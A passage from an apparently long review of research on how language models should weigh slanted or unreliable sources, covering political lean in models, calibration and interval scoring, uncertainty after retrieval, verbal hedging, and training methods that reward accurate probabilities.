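Khandoga and colleagues also report that when the English material raised a forecast, the change was in the wrong direction 64–72% of the time. A control model whose training data included the outcomes did no better, which they take as evidence that the error comes from the text. But only 3 of the 65 territorial markets resolved yes, so most prices had to fall eventually. Most upward changes would therefore have been wrong whatever caused them, which makes the average shifts better evidence of a slant.

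On average, the models moved further from the forecasts they made without the news, whereas a model that suspected a slant would have stayed closer to them. The researchers didn't warn the models that the news might be slanted, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would have helped.

### The model's own leaning

The model itself can also slant answers. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) studied language models' daily predictions of how voters would rate the candidates in the 2024 US election. All nine model set-ups they could compare overestimated the share of voters with a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10–15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted over 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller, at 5–10 points, and whether the predictions were too high or too low depended on the poll.

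Models without internet access made the same error, so retrieved pages can't be the only cause. Internet access didn't consistently reduce the error either. The training data may have over-represented Harris's supporters. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Models can give slanted answers even when their sources are politically balanced. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models three articles on the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers had labelled some facts as slanted, meaning that including them could sway a reader even if they were true. Across 1,907 questions, the models repeated slanted facts from some sides more than others, and the side they favoured most changed between model generations. Four methods for reducing bias worked mainly by shortening the answers.

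People only moderately agree on which facts are slanted, so the exact figures are uncertain. But each side supplied one article, and the researchers' measures accounted for differences in how many slanted facts each side offered. The imbalance therefore came at least partly from the models' choices.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening or removing this pattern as the model wrote changed the political stance of its answers and sometimes led it to invent authorities.

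Developers can separate a model's own bias from that of its sources by giving it equally slanted sources from both sides of a question with a known answer. Suppose a party's true support is 50%. A model estimates 58% after reading pages that favour the party, and 48% after reading equally slanted pages that oppose it. The average is 53%, so the model leans towards the party by 3 points, and the sources move its estimate by 5 points in either direction. A correction for the model's own lean should apply whatever it reads, while a correction for source bias should depend on the pages.

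### Arguments that don't fit the speaker

A model may also judge an argument by whether it suits the politics of the person making it. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, a paper first published in January and revised in October, describes a preregistered test of this. Five chat models and one automated evaluator rated the strength of six fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 1, while Loi varied the name of the supposed source. These are GPT-6 Sol's average ratings for two arguments about US policy on AI:

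| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The gap between the groups appears only for the national-security argument, which is an unexpected one for an anti-war group to make. If Sol just trusted CODEPINK less, both of CODEPINK's ratings would be lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed gaps that depended on the text, while GPT-4o showed little. Loi didn't include versions without a source, so we can't tell whether Sol lowered its ratings for CODEPINK or raised them for College Republicans.

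The strength of an argument that a reader can check shouldn't depend on who makes it. With testimony, though, the reader has to rely on the source, so a statement against the source's leaning is usually stronger evidence. For example, the opponents' admission that the council had no plan to double the congestion charge lowered the probability of a plan from 10% to 5.3%.

An unexpected statement may also be a fake. Suppose false quotations of such an admission circulate in a further 10% of cases, whether or not there is a plan. The model would then see an admission in 15% of cases with a plan and 20% of cases without one, and the probability becomes

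$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.15}{0.10 \times 0.15 + 0.90 \times 0.20} = 7.7\%$$

Doubt about the attribution moves the probability back towards 10%, but it is no reason to go above 10% or to call the argument itself weak.

In Loi's earlier, exploratory tests, a surprising source could lower or raise Claude Sonnet 4's rating of an argument. The model lowered its rating of an argument for Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.60 when the source was a Social Democrat, partly because the position seemed out of character. In another conversation, it raised its rating of an argument for loosening the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the source was a politician known for fiscal conservatism. Loi argues that models need explicit rules for when a source matters, and that these rules should apply equally to all political sides.

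### Reweighting and widening

An analyst can correct part of a survey's skew by reweighting if the survey reports who answered. Suppose 1,000 people in an online panel answer the question about the congestion charge. Left-leaning people make up 70% of the panel but half of the city, and 80% of them support the charge, compared with 30% of right-leaning people.

- **Unweighted:** 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%
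- **Reweighted:** 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

Reweighting moves the estimate by 10 points, and sampling error gives a 90% interval of about 52–58%. But reweighting assumes that left- and right-leaning panellists are typical of residents with the same leaning. If, within each group, people who like the charge are more likely to respond, reweighting by party doesn't remove that bias. Allowing for a remaining bias with a standard deviation of 4 points widens the interval to 48–62%.

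The vaccine surveys suggest that this allowance can matter more than the weights. The Census survey weighted its replies by education and race and was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political leaning contributed, since it is related to both vaccination and answering surveys. Neither of the two big surveys recorded political leaning, and US Census agencies aren't allowed to ask about it. When the researchers reweighted one Axios–Ipsos survey using only Facebook's variables, its error grew by only 1 point, so most of its advantage came from recruiting people more carefully.

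Statisticians can also model the link between people's answers and their willingness to respond. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026) does this for questions from a US election survey. The estimated correlation ranged from almost zero to about 0.5 across questions, so no single correction would suit a whole survey.

Language models aren't yet a good substitute for the missing people. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) found that partial pooling, a standard statistical method that uses data from the rest of the sample to help estimate results for small groups, gave better estimates than simulated respondents. Reweighting could fail in small samples because some combinations of sex, age and education contained too few people for any set of weights to match the population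 on all three. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) found that one model's answer probabilities didn't match how often real people gave each answer, though it tested only a few selected yes/no questions.

There seem to be no direct tests of whether models widen their intervals correctly when a source may be biased. The experiments on models described here measured shifts in probabilities, percentages or ratings. None changed the description of who answered a poll and checked whether the model's interval widened by the right amount. A researcher could do this by attributing the same 71% to a random sample, a volunteer panel and a campaign's mailing list, then comparing the model's intervals.

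A model that reads a web page often has only the headline figure. It can reweight the results if the page breaks them down by party and the model has the population's party make-up. Otherwise, it has to treat the skew as a bias of uncertain size, as with the mailing list.

### Equal suspicion and false balance

A model can be equally suspicious of both political sides without treating their claims as equally likely. Suppose a vaccine is 95% likely to be safe, based on large trials. One party's website says it is safe, and the other party's equally partisan website says it isn't. The two statements cancel out, so the probability stays at 95%.

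Equal treatment can also produce unequal discounts. If one side's outlets have been wrong more often on a subject, or have used worse methods, the same rule should give them less weight on it. This may look partisan, and people will dispute the records. That dispute has practical consequences because of US government rules on neutral models, which a later section covers.

The same reasoning applies to polls, which underestimated Trump's support in both 2016 and 2020. That is some reason to shift later polls in his favour, even though earlier errors averaged out between the parties. But two elections are weak evidence, and pollsters try to correct their mistakes, so the shift should be small and the interval should allow for an error in the other direction.

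Developers can test whether a model treats sources equally by swapping the party labels on two sources while keeping their track records and methods the same. If how much the model discounts each source changes when the labels are swapped, the model is basing its discounts on party.

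## How to tell warranted uncertainty from hedging

A test that uses only biased sources can't distinguish warranted uncertainty from hedging, because a model that widens its interval for every source will also widen it for the biased ones. Widening is warranted if less reliable evidence lowers the model's confidence by as much as it lowers the model's chance of being right, while uncertainty that doesn't track that chance is hedging.

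Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, express almost the same condition as an equation. Let $c(x)$ be the model's confidence with evidence $x$, and $p(x)$ the chance that its answer is right. For any two sets of evidence on the same question,

$$c(x_2) - c(x_1) \approx p(x_2) - p(x_1)$$

The experiments remove evidence rather than make it less reliable, but the condition applies in both cases. They estimate $p(x)$ by having the model answer ten times and counting the right answers, so $p(x)$ depends on the model as well as the evidence. If a partisan page covers a fact the model already knows well, the model's accuracy may not fall, in which case its confidence shouldn't either.

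### What overall calibration misses

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of questions using good sources and partisan ones, and is right 90% of the time with the good sources and 60% of the time with the partisan ones. If its stated confidence is always 75%, it looks calibrated overall, like the earlier model whose stated confidence was always 80%. But it is underconfident by 15 points with good sources and overconfident by 15 points with partisan ones.

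The remedy is to require calibration within each source condition $s$, where errors in different conditions can't cancel:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{condition} = s) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and } s$$

Here are four ways the same model could state its confidence:

| Confidence with good and partisan sources | Average confidence minus accuracy (points) | Fall in confidence (correct: 30 points) | Expected Brier score |
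|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 60% and 60% | −15 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 70% and 40% | −20 | 30 | 0.205 |
| 90% and 60% | 0 | 30 | 0.165 |

Only the last model is calibrated in both conditions. A model that gives 70% and 40% lowers its confidence by the right amount but is underconfident in both, so a test has to check the level of confidence as well as the change.

The last row has the best Brier score, but the score doesn't show what is wrong with the others. The second and third rows score nearly the same for different reasons. Li and colleagues prove that the average squared gap between confidence and the chance of being right has two parts. One comes from misjudging how hard each question is on average, and the other from failing to follow changes in the evidence. If every question appears once with each kind of source, the first part is zero for the model whose confidence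 is always 75%. The second part is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, which is exactly how much worse its Brier score is than the best one.

Conditions can overlap, since a page may be both partisan and five years old. Multicalibration extends the requirement to overlapping groups, and *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies it to language models. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) measures the error in each group by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level and weighting it by how often the model outputs that level.

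Finer groups need more data. Measuring an accuracy of 60% to within 5 points takes about 370 questions per condition, so a researcher who splits the sources by age, party and method will soon run out of questions.

Calibration within each condition also doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. Suppose half of the answers based on partisan pages are right 80% of the time and the other half 40%. A model that assigns 60% to all of them is calibrated in that condition and has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A model that assigned 80% to the first half and 40% to the second would score 0.20. Researchers should also report sharpness for each condition and compare it between models with similar calibration. If training makes a model's forecasts less sharp on both good and partisan sources without improving calibration, the model has probably learned to hedge.

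### Scoring an interval

Errors can cancel in the same way for intervals. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, note that many methods produce fixed-width intervals, which contain the truth at the right rate overall even though some cases are much harder to predict than others.

The interval score combines width and coverage in one number. For a 90% interval from $l$ to $u$ and a true value $y$, it is

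$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{0.1} \times (\text{distance from } y \text{ to the interval})$$

The distance is zero if the interval contains $y$, and lower scores are better. In general, the 0.1 is one minus the confidence level.

Suppose one model's intervals are 4 points wide and sometimes miss by 5 points. Each miss adds 20 × 5 = 100 to the score, so with a miss rate of $m$ the average score is $4 + 100m$. Another model's intervals are 20 points wide and never miss, so they always score 20. The averages are equal when $4 + 100m = 20$, or $m = 0.16$. If the narrow intervals miss more than 16% of the time, the wide ones have the lower, and so better, average score.

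A 90% interval should miss 10% of the time, but the break-even rate is higher because the wide intervals are also poorly chosen. Moving the upper end out by one point always adds 1 to the penalty, and removes about 20 whenever the truth lies beyond it. This is worthwhile only while the truth has more than a 5% chance of lying beyond that end. The same applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 5% chance on each side, and a forecaster has no reason to exaggerate or hide uncertainty.

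For the poll showing 71% support for the congestion charge, the interval with the best expected score depends on where the replies came from. The table gives the expected scores if the 500 replies came from a random sample and if they came from a mailing list whose bias has a standard deviation of 10 points and is equally likely to raise or lower the measured support.

| Interval | Random sample | Mailing list |
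|---|---|---|
| 68–74% | 8 | 111 |
| 54–88% | 34 | 42 |

With equal numbers of both kinds of poll, a model averages 60 if it always gives the narrow interval, 38 if it always gives the wide one, and 25 if it matches the interval to the source.

Allen and colleagues split the average interval score into three parts: how unpredictable the quantities are, how well the intervals distinguish between cases, and how miscalibrated they are. If a model gives the same interval every time, the second part is zero, however often the interval contains the truth. The second part is therefore a useful check for blanket widening.

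*QuantSightBench* tested 11 models on 1,000 forecasting questions and let them search a fixed collection of news articles. It used the interval score, calculated on logarithms so that questions with answers in the billions wouldn't dominate. No model's 90% intervals contained the truth 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, GPT-5.4 reached 75.3% and DeepSeek v3.2 only 61.5%. Wide intervals didn't guarantee good coverage, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's were fairly wide but contained the truth only 68% of the time.

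All 11 models tended to give wider intervals when their estimates were further from the truth, so they weren't just adding a fixed margin. But the benchmark doesn't vary the reliability of the articles, so the models may have recognised hard questions without judging the sources.

### Five axioms for uncertainty after retrieval

Retrieving a document should sometimes raise a model's uncertainty and sometimes lower it. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out five axioms that compare a model's uncertainty before and after it reads a document:

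| Axiom | Model's answer | Document | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Stays the same | Supports it | Fall |
| Negatively consistent | Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise |
| Positively changed | Changes | Contradicts the old answer and supports the new one | Fall |
| Negatively changed | Changes | Supports the old answer and contradicts the new one | Rise |
| Neutrally consistent | Stays the same | Is irrelevant | Stay about the same |

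None of seven methods for estimating uncertainty, including semantic entropy, met all five axioms in tests on two small and now old models, Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B. Uncertainty usually fell after retrieval whatever the document contained, which satisfied the two "positive" axioms but violated the two "negative" ones. On one set of questions, when retrieval changed Llama's answer from right to wrong, average semantic entropy fell from 4.19 to 3.41.

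Irrelevant documents also lowered average uncertainty across all the questions in that set, from 4.86 to 4.37 for Llama and from 5.66 to 3.73 for Mistral. But when Llama kept its original answer, irrelevant documents mostly raised its uncertainty slightly.

The axioms assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself, so they need adapting for biased sources. How much a document changes the model's uncertainty should depend on how reliable its source is. A page from campaigners who would say the same thing whatever the facts should barely change the model's uncertainty, even if it contradicts the model's answer.

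The two axioms for changed answers also assume that a right answer should always have lower uncertainty than a wrong one. That can't always hold, because even a calibrated model gets one in ten of its answers wrong when it is 90% confident. So a method may be sound even if it occasionally violates these axioms, but not if it violates them on average.

Soudani and colleagues propose correcting a method's uncertainty $U$ with a multiplier:

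$$U_{\text{corrected}} = (k_4 - k_1 E - k_2 R_1 - k_3 R_2)\,U$$

$E$ is the similarity between the answers before and after retrieval. $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how strongly the document supports the old and new answers. All three run from 0 to 1. In the best-performing version, a fact-checking model supplies $R_1$ and $R_2$, and $k_1$ to $k_4$ are 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. If the answer stays the same, the multiplier is 1.20 − 1.00 = 0.20 when the document fully supports it and 1.15 when the document gives it no support.

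With this correction, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama rose from 0.67 to 0.76, from 0.73 to 0.80 and from 0.64 to 0.72 on three sets of questions. But the correction could do harm when the source is biased. If the campaigners' page gives a figure of 71% and the model repeats it, the formula cuts uncertainty by 80%. The formula measures whether the answer agrees with the document, so it is safe only if something else has already checked the document. Multiplying $R_1$ and $R_2$ by an estimate of the source's reliability might help.

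### Doubt expressed in words

Algoverse's *BLUFF-1000*, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether models' wording reflects the quality of their sources. It has 500 questions from ten fields, each with a clear set of sources and an ambiguous one, which gives 1,000 answers per model. It introduces two metrics:

- The Ambiguity Sensitivity Index measures whether the model becomes less confident and hedges more when the sources go from clear to ambiguous.
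- The Verbal Uncertainty Index measures whether the model hedges the answers that turn out to be wrong. It is an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of hedged answers that are wrong) with recall $R$ (the share of wrong answers that the model hedges) as $2PR/(P+R)$.

Algoverse found that hedging was out of line with source quality in all seven models it tested, but calls the results "initial indications".

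Neither metric fully separates warranted doubt from hedging. A model could do well on the first by becoming far too cautious with ambiguous sources. To see the problem with the second, suppose the model that is right 90% of the time with good sources and 60% with partisan ones gives 50 answers with each. It gets 5 wrong with good sources and 20 wrong with partisan ones.

| What the model hedges | Precision | Recall | F1 |
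|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 answers from partisan sources | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| All 100 answers | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 50 answers at random | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The first model uses "probably" exactly when it should but scores only 0.53, because an answer marked "probably" can still be right. Hedging every answer scores better than hedging at random, although neither helps the user know which answers to trust.

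Studies from 2026 suggest that a model's doubt is a weak sign that its answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The presence and strength of hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) is more encouraging. Missing information lowered confidence by about 5 points, and confidence was about 5 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, even after adjusting for the strength of the evidence. However, the drop for missing information is the right size only if accuracy also fell by about 5 points.

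Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, without special training, on questions that need three linked paragraphs to answer. Given only the first two, the model gave a 71% probability that it could answer, but it was right 6% of the time. The researchers also calculated the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success as models received more evidence. For confidence stated in words, the correlation was 0.25 to 0.41 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.22 to 0.35 for Qwen3.8-27B, depending on the questions. Even a correlation of 1 wouldn't show that confidence changed by the right amount, since a model whose confidence always moved a tenth as far as it should would also score 1.

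Making a system more cautious can also reduce its confidence in good answers. *I Don't Know* (2026) tested this by adding a step in which the system reflects on its own certainty. The table shows how many of 30 questions the system answered confidently in that test.

| System | Relevant documents | Incomplete documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 22 | 19 |
| GPT with reflection | 12 | 6 |
| Mistral | 19 | 8 |
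| Mistral with reflection | 11 | 3 |

Reflection widened the gap between relevant and incomplete documents from 3 questions to 6 for GPT, but narrowed it from 11 to 8 for Mistral. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. The loss of 8 to 10 confident answers with relevant documents is clearer and looks more like general caution than a response to missing evidence.

### A matched test

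A better test would keep the question and the reported figure the same and change only what bears on reliability. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes something similar for conflicts between documents and stored knowledge. It pairs each question with a true update, a plausible false one and insufficient evidence, and varies dates and origins without changing the possible answers. For the congestion charge, the versions could be:

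| What the model receives | Correct response | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of 500 adults showing 71% support | A narrower interval than with no page | Ignoring all documents |
| A mailing-list poll of 500 people showing 71% support | A lower estimate and a wider interval than with the random sample | Ignoring the source, or hedging equally on everything |
| An article of the same length about the city's parks | The same interval as with no page | Reacting to any extra text |
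| The mailing-list page, with a question about the date of the council's vote | Little or no loss of confidence | Reacting to the word "campaign" |
| The same pages in a different order | No change | Relying on position |
| The same poll and method, with the party names swapped | No change, unless the parties' records differ | Discounting by political side |

A model has to pass all of these tests, because one that always answers "40–80%" would pass the tests of order and party names, and the parks article wouldn't change its answer either. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also notes that a constant output would look perfectly stable. It found that order matters. When the researchers put the evidence before the definitions of the possible answers, only 70.8% and 81.3% of estimates in two tests stayed equivalent.

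Dates and other labels need to vary independently of reliability. If the random sample were always newer than the mailing-list poll, a model could pass by preferring the later date. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models favored newer sources more consistently than they followed explicit information about reliability.

A single question can show whether a model's confidence moves in the right direction, but testing whether it moves by the right amount takes many questions with known answers. The flawed sources in those questions should be right about as often as similar sources are in practice. In the incorrect-page condition of Han and colleagues' health experiment, the page was always wrong by design, so a model that sensibly gave such pages a 60% chance of being right would look badly overconfident. Ashkinaze and colleagues' source discernment measure has a related limit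 because it tests whether more reliable outlets produce larger updates, but not whether those updates are the right size.

### Questions without a known answer

Researchers can invent problems that have an exact correct probability, as Shao and colleagues did with related reports, so that they don't need real answers. For real questions, they can wait for the outcome. *QuantSightBench* drew its articles from January to August 2025 and its questions from events reported between September 2025 and January 2026. It used only models whose training data ended before September 2025, so neither the articles nor the models' training data should contain the answers.

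In practice, the model may still have access to some answers. One of the benchmark's example questions asks how much annual climate finance rich countries agreed to provide by 2035, a figure they had settled in November 2024. Questions like this make a model's coverage overstate its forecasting ability. Outcomes can also depend on one another, as in the seven battleground states in 2024, which lowers the effective number of questions. Most opinion polls are never checked against an outcome, because nobody later counts the views of every adult in the population polled.

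Calibration doesn't apply to questions of value, such as whether a congestion charge is fair. Researchers can still check whether the model describes the main positions accurately and treats equally strong arguments from each side alike. If the question is ambiguous, they can check whether the model says which meaning it chose. Models rarely do so. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 27 of 471 responses to questions with missing context stated an assumption or mentioned the gap before answering.

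Researchers often have another language model grade such answers, but this judge introduces its own errors. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that the judge has to choose one interpretation of criteria that people reasonably interpret differently. Its example is an OpenAI test for political bias in which the judge looks for faults such as "asymmetric coverage". Two people could disagree about whether an answer on the congestion charge has that fault, but the judge's score would not show their disagreement.

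Judges may also penalise the behaviour a test is meant to find. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty* (2025) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against answers with phrases that express confidence or doubt, and more strongly against doubt. With a judge like this, a model that correctly says "probably" after reading a partisan page could score worse than one that states the same answer flatly. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing the expressions of doubt before the judge decides whether the answer is right, and scoring the model's stated probability separately with the Brier score.

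## Training models to lower confidence for the right reasons

Few models would pass such a matched test without further training. Developers can train them on worked examples, reward them for accurate probabilities, or give them problems with an exact answer to imitate. All three have improved calibration in experiments, though mostly when evidence was missing, irrelevant or artificially altered, rather than from a biased source.

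### Worked examples

Liu and colleagues designed their training method, NOVA, after measuring how extra passages affect confidence. They gave small open-weight models one passage containing the right answer, then added two more passages. When the added passages supported wrong answers, Llama-3.1-8B's average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.09 to about 0.5. The models were wrong far more often, but their average confidence barely changed. Adding two irrelevant passages instead made the models more confident.

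The researchers proposed three rules in response:

- **Contradiction:** if a retrieved passage supports a wrong answer, the model can't tell which passages to trust, so it should give the answer and confidence it would have given without any documents.
- **Irrelevant passages:** these should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
- **No useful passage:** the model should answer from its stored knowledge.

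To turn the rules into training data, they took questions from HotpotQA, a set whose questions require facts from more than one page, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write misleading and irrelevant passages. Each of four models answered every question 16 times. It judged each passage and the set as a whole before giving an answer and a confidence. The researchers then filtered the responses. These are the numbers for Llama-3.1-8B:

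| Kept after each step | Responses |
|---|---|
| Everything | 96,000 |
| Readable answer, confidence and judgements | 78,200 |
| Correct judgements of the passages | 35,255 |
| Reasoning that applies the rules | 28,790 |
| The response with the best Brier score for each question | 4,895 |
| Questions with a surviving response from all four models | 2,801 |
| Equal numbers of each type of passage set | 1,945 |

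Choosing the response with the best Brier score gives the training set a larger share of confident, correct answers than the model's true accuracy justifies. The score favours honest probabilities on average, but here the researchers choose a response after checking the answer. Suppose a model is right half the time and its confidence varies between 40% and 90%. A right answer at 90% scores 0.01 and a wrong one at 40% scores 0.16, so the filter keeps the right one.

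Each model trained on its own surviving responses. The table averages the results over the four models and four sets of questions.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.66 |
| Prompt containing the rules | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidences only | 0.406 | 0.65 |
| NOVA | 0.296 | 0.73 |

The ECE fell by 10.9 points. Liu and colleagues call this an in-domain result, although only one of the four question sets supplied training questions. Their out-of-domain result, a fall of 8.0 points, comes from two of the same sets, with five passages instead of three. With passages from a real search of Wikipedia, the ECE fell by 19.1 points for one of the two search methods. Even so, an ECE of 0.296 means confidence was still off by about 30 points on average.

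NOVA improved both ECE and AUROC. Training on the same answers and confidences without the written reasoning did not help on average, so the judgements about passages seem to matter. Putting the rules in the prompt achieved half the reduction in ECE but slightly lowered AUROC, which suggests it mostly made the models less confident in general.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the ordinary model's responses with NOVA's for one type of passage set at a time. Each replacement reduced ECE in both models they tested. This shows that NOVA helps with every type, but it doesn't show that every rule is necessary, because the replacements came from a model trained on all three rules. Accuracy rose by 1–2 points in three of the models and fell by about 5 in Llama-3.1-8B.

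### When the correction is right

A model that follows the rule about contradiction discards good evidence along with bad. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model must name the home planet of Maggie's father in *The Simpsons*. One passage gives the correct answer, Rigel VII, and two others name different planets. The untrained model chose a wrong planet with 80% confidence. The trained model detected the conflict and lowered its confidence to 10%, which is much safer, but it still didn't use the correct passage.

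The cost is higher when stored knowledge is out of date. Suppose a model learned five years ago that the congestion charge was £8, and gives a 61% chance that it still is. It retrieves an old article that says £8 and a current council page that says the charge has changed. The article would say £8 either way, so it adds nothing. If the council's page would report a change in 95% of cases where there was one and 2% where there wasn't, the probability that the charge is still £8 is

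$$\frac{0.61 \times 0.02}{0.61 \times 0.02 + 0.39 \times 0.95} = 0.03$$

Under the rule, the model would ignore both pages and stay at 61%. Its expected Brier score would be 0.37 instead of 0.03.

The rule gives the right answer when the conflicting reports are equally reliable and independent, because they cancel out. The two local papers that disagreed about doubling the charge are an example. The rule is also reasonable when nothing in the passages indicates which to trust. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a contradicting passage may be correct, and describe the rule as a cautious fallback rather than the best way to settle every conflict. But a model that followed the rule strictly would be easy to manipulate, because one planted page that contradicted the others would make it disregard them all.

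### Rewarding accurate probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a correct guess gets the same score as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this score. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

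$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. As with any Brier score, the expected penalty is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Subtracting this from the expected score for correctness, $p$, gives

$$E[R] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when $c = p$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The reward is then $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose confidence is easier to get right.

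With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, this earns 0, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, earns 0.09 on average. Not every proper scoring rule works here. With a logarithmic penalty, the same 30% answer would earn −0.31 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

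Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model had to detect when evidence was missing.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
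| With the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The penalty nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training and reduced accuracy by about a point. On other kinds of question, training halved the error but left it large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

**Rewards for declining to answer.** Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, also let the model say "I don't know". Their reward for an answer is

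$$2y - 1 - 0.5\,(c - y)^2$$

where $c$ is the average probability of the answer's tokens, not a number that the model states. The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. If one of four attempts is right, the method estimates an 81% chance that the model would be right less than half the time, and abstaining earns 0.31. If three of four are right, abstaining earns −0.31.

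The proof for stated confidence doesn't directly apply to token probabilities. A stated number is part of the response, so training can make one number more likely than another. Token probabilities depend on the model's weights, and the training doesn't account for how these probabilities change when the weights change.

Across two models and three question sets, average ECE fell from 0.349 to 0.242, a relative reduction of 30.8%. This ECE covers only the questions the models answered, so abstaining on hard ones can lower it. The reported scores imply that the share of Natural Questions that Llama-3-8B answered fell from about 64% to 39%. Wrong answers fell from 37% of all questions in that set to 12%, while right answers stayed at about 27%. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't involve judging sources, and the main results combine good and bad passages.

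### What a reward can't do alone

A reward for accurate probabilities only encourages a model to distinguish between sources if doing so pays. Take the model that is right 90% of the time with good sources and 60% with partisan ones. If a share $s$ of its training questions use partisan sources, and it states its average accuracy every time, it loses

$$s(1-s) \times 0.3^2$$

compared with a model that tells the sources apart. That is 0.0225 if half the questions use partisan sources, 0.0018 if 2% do, and nothing if none do. Training on Damani and colleagues' questions rewards a model for noticing missing paragraphs. It offers no reward for noticing that a pollster used a campaign's mailing list, because no question depends on that.

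The model also has to be able to recognise the flaw. If the prompt omits a page's publisher and date, or the flawed pages look like the sound ones, the best it can do is state an average confidence for both. If all the flawed pages share an irrelevant feature, such as the style of the language model that wrote them, it may learn to respond to that feature instead of the flaw. Chen and colleagues' classifier had this problem. It detected swapped names well but most real conflicts badly.

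In training data, as in test data, flawed pages should be right about as often as they are in real use. If every partisan page in the training data is wrong, the model will be rewarded for treating a partisan page's claim as evidence that the claim is false, and it will make mistakes when such pages are right.

### Forecasting questions

Forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known avoid some of these artificial features, because journalists wrote the articles before anyone knew the answer. The outcomes can still leak through the prompt or the model's original training data, as Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Training would then reward the model for confidently recalling answers instead of weighing evidence.

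In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers had trained with reinforcement learning on roughly 50,000 forecasting questions with news articles in the prompt. The model was still overconfident: its stated confidence averaged about 50%, but it was right about 37% of the time. When its stated confidence was 93%, it was right 70% of the time.

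The model had learned to rely heavily on the articles. Its accuracy was 86–94% when they mentioned the right answer and 26–33% when they didn't. To test whether a bad article would mislead it, the researchers added one containing false evidence, written by another language model, to each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it openly on 81% of the questions. On 15%, it mentioned the article but did not adopt its false evidence.

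An article is normally some evidence, so a modest shift in the forecast would be reasonable, but the forecaster treated any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. If almost all the articles in training were genuine, as seems likely, the reward rarely penalized this. Training on real outcomes therefore still needs to include bad sources.

### Confidence in a model's internal state

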